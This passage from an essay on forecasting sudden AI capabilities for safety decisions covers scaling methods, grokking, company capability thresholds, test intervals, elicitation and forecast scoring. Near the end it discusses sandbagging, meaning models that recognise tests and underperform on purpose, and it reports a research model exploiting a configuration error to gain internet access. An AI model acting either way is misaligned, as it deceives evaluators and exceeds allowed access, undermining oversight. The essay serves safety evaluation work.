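| Writing short programs, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% too high |
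| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% too high |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the error of 0.05%, the smallest of the four. The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used to predict it, and used about 2.6 times the training computation because the amount of training text grew with model size. No success rate reached 6%, so the test did not follow any ability from rare success to reliable success.

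The method failed on eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts.

The faster growth cannot come from combining several steps in one task. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms that can each solve the task. A mechanism that almost never works in small models but improves quickly could then become the main one in larger models. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but this is weak evidence because the curve also had twice as many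 adjustable constants.

PassUntil also does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model with no ability still passes by guessing. For a dangerous ability, testers would need a safe way to check thousands of attempts automatically.

### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models that could not yet do a task, meaning they trained them further on examples of it. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that were given only a few examples in a prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it appeared in weaker models still.

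The forecast runs this relationship backwards. Snell and colleagues describe performance as flat until loss $L$ falls to a threshold $E$, then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are fitted constants. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.12 with 5,000 examples and falls by 0.12 each time the number of examples shrinks tenfold. With the five examples that fit in a prompt, it should be 1.76. A developer who can predict when a future model will reach that loss can predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

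The researchers fitted the equations to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved during training, and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. The four benchmarks covered general exam questions, mathematical word problems, common sense and grammar. With all the saved copies, each forecast fell within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. The researchers then removed the more advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. They could forecast across about a fourfold increase in training computation for exams and mathematics, but only about a twofold increase for common sense and grammar.

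Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which looked ahead by a factor of 1,000. But those forecasts covered abilities that smaller models already had to some extent, and OpenAI did not disclose its method, as Berti and colleagues note.

The researchers also made one forecast about an ability that had not yet appeared. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers predicted that a larger model of the same kind would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they would have needed a larger model trained on the same data.

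In this example, a small error in loss also corresponds to a large difference in model size. The predicted threshold was 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it required a model more than four times as large. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would correspond to nearly a threefold difference in size. The difference is probably smaller for the models in the main tests, which are smaller and whose loss falls faster with size. Even so, a forecast could count as successful when its error was a large fraction of the distance between the existing models and the predicted threshold.

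Nobody yet knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or just bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. A developer also needs examples of the task, often several hundred, so to forecast a dangerous ability they would have to collect demonstrations of it and train a model on them.

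### Predicting one ability from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, rather than training new ones. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first reflected general capability, and the others put more weight on reasoning and programming.

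If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's combined scores, the forecast for a new task is an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3 + c)}}$$

with the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ fitted to weaker models. Using many families gives more points along the curve, so a rise that looked like a jump within one family may turn out to be smooth.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest LLaMA 2 and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse, because some model families get more capability out of the same computation than others. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents from weaker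 models.

For the arithmetic tasks, however, the usual cutoff left so many nearly perfect models in the fitting data that the forecast was trivial. The researchers therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. In a real forecast, forecasters would not know where the rise would happen, so they could not choose a cutoff that made the test informative.

The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The curves still predicted well, even for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is better evidence than a test on existing models, because the researchers could not adjust the curves to suit the new results. But the tasks were already well known for abilities that had appeared in earlier models, so the check shows that the curves extend to new models. It does not show that the method can predict which new abilities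 will appear.

A forecast for Llama 3.1 also requires that model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, which don't exist until it has been trained. Within a model family, the combined scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, so a developer could predict the scores first and then use them to predict the new ability. Any error in the first step would carry over into the second. The method is easier to use just after training, when a company has results from cheap tests and wants to know which expensive ones to run.

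### A change inside the network

The clearest sign of gradual change before a jump comes from a network small enough for researchers to work out how it calculates. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 whenever the total was 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

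A model trained to do sums soon got nearly all its training examples right but failed on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed and abrupt generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation, much as moving a clock's hour hand five hours past nine brings it to two. The network turns each number into angles on circles, combines the angles and reads off the answer. It uses five main frequencies, each of which sets how much the angle on one circle changes when the number goes up by one. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

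The researchers used this knowledge to track the two ways of solving the task separately. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, to see how well the rotation method worked on its own, and then with only those five removed, to see how well the network did without it. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new sums jumped. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. The jump came later, as a training rule that favours small parameters removed those answers.

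This measure has a serious flaw as a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished network and only then looked for them in earlier copies. Someone watching the training as it happened would not have known which frequencies to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes working backward from the finished model as the usual practice, and says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking.

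Understanding a mechanism can still lead to predictions. According to the survey, other researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising parts of the network. They used this explanation to predict two new effects, which they then found in experiments. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it during further training on too few examples. A developer might similarly work out how one model performs a task, then look for the same mechanism in a larger successor during training. That would be a forecast only if the successor used the same mechanism and the developer had decided in advance how much of the mechanism would count as a warning.

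### The false alarms nobody has counted

Nearly all the AI forecasts described here concern abilities that had already appeared in larger models. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which their larger models were known to succeed, and Nanda and colleagues studied a task on which small networks reliably grok. This is reasonable when developing a method, because a forecast can't be checked without a known answer. But Boettiger and Hastings criticised the same kind of selection in ecology. If every test case ends with an ability appearing, a method that always predicts success would get a perfect score.

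These methods could predict abilities that never appear. Snell and colleagues' formula could produce a threshold for any task on which fine-tuning helps, including one that larger models would never manage without fine-tuning. A slight rise in PassUntil scores could continue, or it could level off at a success rate too low to matter. The published tests show how close the predictions came for abilities that did appear, but not how many abilities the same methods would have predicted wrongly.

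To count false alarms, researchers would need to choose the tasks before training the larger model, by a rule that didn't depend on which ones they expected it to learn. Suppose they chose 200 tasks that small models fail, made a forecast for each, and the larger model could then do 20 of them. If the method had predicted success on 16 of those 20 and also on 36 of the other 180, it would have predicted 80% of the new abilities, but only 16 of its 52 warnings would have been right. If researchers had tested the method only on the 20 successes, they would have found the 80% but missed the 36 false alarms.

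Tasks that models remain unable to do would partly serve the purpose of Carpenter's reference lake, by showing how often a method gives a warning when nothing is about to change. They would not remove the role of chance in training, which Zhao and colleagues demonstrated, so one training run is not enough to judge a single forecast that an ability has a 30% chance of appearing. Developers could still check many such forecasts together by seeing whether about 30% of the abilities appeared.

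## Writing a forecast of a sudden capability that a safety decision can use

An AI company has to decide whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let its staff use it, and whether to release it. It can test the finished model before release, but it needs a forecast before training because there is no model to test yet. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI conceded that these documents could not yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". "Emergent" here seems to mean little more than hard to foresee. A safety team mainly needs to know whether a dangerous ability could arrive before the team is ready for it, whether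 or not the model's components explain that ability.

### Capability thresholds in current policies

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company plans to strengthen its protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical threshold until it had specified those safeguards.

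Some thresholds include numbers. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI makes gains as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 (for example, four weeks each) and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the pace lasted three months, OpenAI would make about three such gains before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The alternative sign, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but it is easier to disagree about what counts as superhuman.

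Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar threshold with an explicit baseline. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. In its example, better algorithms and more computation normally give a ninefold gain in a year. At double the rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

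This threshold is more precise than most, but its baseline has to come from a period before AI contributed much to research. As that period recedes, it gets harder to estimate how fast people would now be progressing without AI. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

Crossing the same capability threshold can lead to different actions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if, for instance, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Predicting what Anthropic will do therefore requires forecasting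 its rivals' models as well as its own.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and says the company applies protections before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement and has limited external accountability.

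CSET describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, outlined a policy that would fit the code. Under this policy, a company would compare its test results with a set of risk tiers and add a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are.

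OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the European code, gives an example of a margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is reasonable if being unprepared costs far more than preparing. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. If $p$ is the probability that the dangerous ability appears, building them is worthwhile when

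$$p > \frac{\text{cost of preparing}}{\text{loss prevented}} = \frac{1}{50} = 2\%$$

A forecast of 10% would then be enough to justify the work, even though the ability would probably not appear.

### Test intervals and response times

Whether a rise is too sudden depends on how often a company tests and how long it needs to respond. Imagine that a model family's success rate on a dangerous task goes from 2% to 40% in four months. If the odds of success grow by the same factor every month, about 2.4, the rates are:

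| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 40% | 61% | 79% |

A company that tests every six months would see 2% and then 79%, and might call this a jump, while one that tests every month would see a steady climb. Suppose both consider 40% dangerous and need two months to build safeguards. The first company learns of the problem in month 6, two months after the rate reaches 40%, and has its safeguards ready in month 8. The second can have them ready in time if it starts work when the rate reaches 5% or 10%. If it waits for 20%, it starts in month 3 and finishes a month late despite its frequent tests.

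The right alarm level therefore depends on the interval between tests, $I$, and the response time, $R$. The ability might pass the alarm level just after a test, so the company has to allow for both:

$$\text{odds at alarm} = \frac{\text{odds at danger}}{g^{\,I+R}}$$

where $g$ is the monthly growth in the odds. With monthly tests, the alarm level is 4.7%. With tests every six months it is 0.06%, or about one success in 1,600 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at those rates, testers would need about 63 attempts in the first case and 4,800 in the second.

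The calculation assumes that growth is steady and the company knows its rate. If growth might be faster, the alarm level has to be lower. If the ability goes from nothing to 40% in one step, no alarm based on the same score will help, and the company will have to rely on other signs, such as the results of fine-tuning smaller models.

New abilities also tend to appear with new models, so testing an unchanged model every month may achieve little. OpenAI ties many of its reviews to events instead. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass one review before staff can use the model outside the research environment and another before public release. An ability could still appear partway through training. The *Preparedness Framework*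 provides for testing a copy saved during development if forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk, so the forecast helps decide when to test.

Companies mostly publish how often they report, not how often they test. Anthropic plans a Risk Report every three to six months, and the information in it may be up to 30 days old when published. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Either company may test more often than it reports, but outsiders can't count on these reports to reveal a four-month rise early enough.

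Response times range from seconds to weeks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this helps only once a person or system has noticed a problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

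Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity ability. OpenAI slowed its work, in part by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Acting on the preliminary evidence gave OpenAI more time than waiting for a firm conclusion would have.

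Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy containing the threshold as Astra approached it. This was no surprise, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the policy before any model became Critical. But a company that works out its response only when a model is near the threshold has to count the time this takes as part of its response time.

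### When better testing looks like a new ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out what a model can do. They may improve the prompt, allow more attempts, provide tools or train the model further on similar tasks. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could achieve. Its testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's parameters, the testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better method later.

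Changes in elicitation can easily make one model look much more capable than another. Suppose that a company tested its old model with last year's tools and its new model with this year's. The scores were 10% and 40%. To find out what caused the difference, it runs the two missing tests:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 33% |
| New model | 15% | 40% |

The new model adds only 5 to 7 percentage points, while the new tools add 23 to 25. A forecaster who credited the whole gain to the model would probably expect too much from the next model and too little from the next set of tools. The new model is still as dangerous as a 40% score implies. The old model is also more dangerous than its original test suggested, even though nobody has retrained it. If the company released the old model because it scored 10%, the company should review that decision.

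Companies can account for improvements after a model's release by measuring how much earlier models improved after theirs. If better tools have typically tripled a model's odds of success in the year after its release, a score of 10% today should count as about 25% in a decision that will last a year.

### A specimen forecast

A harmless task, such as a programming job that takes a skilled person a day, can show what a complete forecast needs. The strongest models are already useful programmers. According to an EconoTimes headline, OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The example therefore uses an invented developer of small models, which has trained versions with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters and plans one with 8 billion.

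The developer divides the job into finding the code that needs changing, writing the change, and fixing any mistakes. It tests each step separately, with people supplying correct work for the earlier steps. Each time the model's size has doubled, the odds of success have doubled for the first two steps and risen eightfold for the third. The developer assumes that these trends will continue and that the success rate for the whole job is the product of the rates for the three steps.

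| Step | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the code | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Writing the change | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Repairing mistakes | 0.4% | 3% | 20% | 67% |
| Whole job, by multiplying | 0.04% | 0.7% | 8% | 40% |

When the developer tried whole jobs on the model with 4 billion parameters, it completed 7 out of 100, close to the predicted 8%. Before training the next model, the developer writes down this forecast:

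| Part of the forecast | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model will complete at least 30 of 100 jobs |
| Components | The three steps, tested separately |
| Baseline | The product of their success rates, 40% |
| Metric | A job counts only if the program passes every hidden test on the model's first attempt |
| Unit | The first training run to finish, tested on jobs that took skilled programmers seven to nine hours |
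| Range of scale | From 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the same training method and mixture of text |
| Elicitation | The same tools as before and up to 5 million tokens per job |
| Probability | 70% |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Refuted by | 29 completed jobs or fewer |

The all-or-nothing metric suits a customer who can't use an unfinished program. Naming the first training run prevents the developer from training several copies and reporting the best. The developer should also keep the jobs out of the training text and decide in advance what happens if it hasn't trained the model by the end of June.

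If the true success rate were 40%, an unlucky choice of jobs would push the result below 30% less than 2% of the time. Most of the 30% chance of failure therefore comes from other sources, including chance in training and the assumption about repairing mistakes. If the odds of repairing mistakes rise fourfold instead of eightfold, the prediction for the whole job falls from 40% to just under 30%.

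A success would show that the ability went from rare to useful within one doubling in size, but not that it was emergent in the sense of going beyond its components. To test that, the developer would measure the three steps again on the new model. If the model completes 60% of the jobs and the new step scores also multiply to 60%, the components still explain the ability, and only the forecast of how they would improve was wrong. If the scores multiply to 40%, either the steps were not independent or the developer had missed something.

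A forecast for a dangerous task should also specify the action that depends on it. For example, a company could commit to building safeguards before training if the probability of crossing its threshold exceeds 5%. Without such a commitment, managers can accept the forecast and still argue that the probability is too low to justify acting.

### Scoring the forecast

A result of 29 jobs would refute the developer's claim but would not show that 70% was the wrong probability. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, 30% of the events given a 70% chance should fail to happen. The Brier score therefore judges many forecasts together. For $n$ yes-or-no forecasts,

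$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to an event and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The developer's forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it came true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't.

Suppose that the developer makes ten such forecasts and seven come true. Its score is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.09 + 3 \times 0.49}{10} = 0.21$$

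Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. So would someone who said 90% every time, because the three confident mistakes would cancel out the benefit of being nearly right about the other seven. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe.

A low Brier score can mislead when the event is rare. If only 5% of the dangerous abilities on a list ever appear, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance will score 0.0475 without helping anyone decide which to prepare for. A useful method has to score lower than that, and its users should also publish how many abilities it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

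### Objections from measurement and secrecy

Companies may choose thresholds because they are easy to measure. Anthropic is focusing its evaluations of automated research on the field of AI, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than other fields. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk closely is that it can measure the relevant ability. This could leave serious risks without a threshold because nobody has a good test for them. Both companies partly address this problem. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers quickly. OpenAI keeps a second list of risks, including long-range autonomy, for which it is still developing tests or watching for effects on its safeguards.

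OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, raises the same problem for the whole industry. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. One suggested measure is perplexity, or $e^{\text{loss}}$. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. Any developer can calculate perplexity, but like loss it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI would combine it with other tests but left the first cutoff open. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair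 until someone sets the numbers, because developers can't be held to a threshold that has no value.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's answer is to use elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Making that estimate requires some idea of how much a model can hide. Testing the steps of a job separately could help. If a model does well on every step but fails nearly all whole jobs, its testers have reason to suspect sandbagging, though it may simply be bad at combining the steps. This check would miss a sandbagging model that also did badly on the steps.

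There may also be too few leading models to tell whether a forecasting method works. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, that is weak evidence of accuracy, because seven or more would happen about 17% of the time even if the true chance of each were 50%. With 50 forecasts, 35 or more would come true only about 0.3% of the time. A company can collect 50 forecasts quickly by predicting many abilities of one model, but if that model turns out unexpectedly strong, most of them may come true together. Spreading the forecasts over several models would be better, including small ones that are cheap to train, although success with small models may not carry over to the largest.

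Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly. Since the deadline depends on when the company makes that determination, a late test also delays publication. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from its public reports. It promises an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It also gives the full report to at least 200 employees.

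OpenAI has begun letting outside groups work inside the company, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. A company could give assessors like these its forecasts, the test questions and its planned response before training begins. The assessors could later publish the scores without revealing the model's design, and the company could not quietly drop the forecasts that failed.
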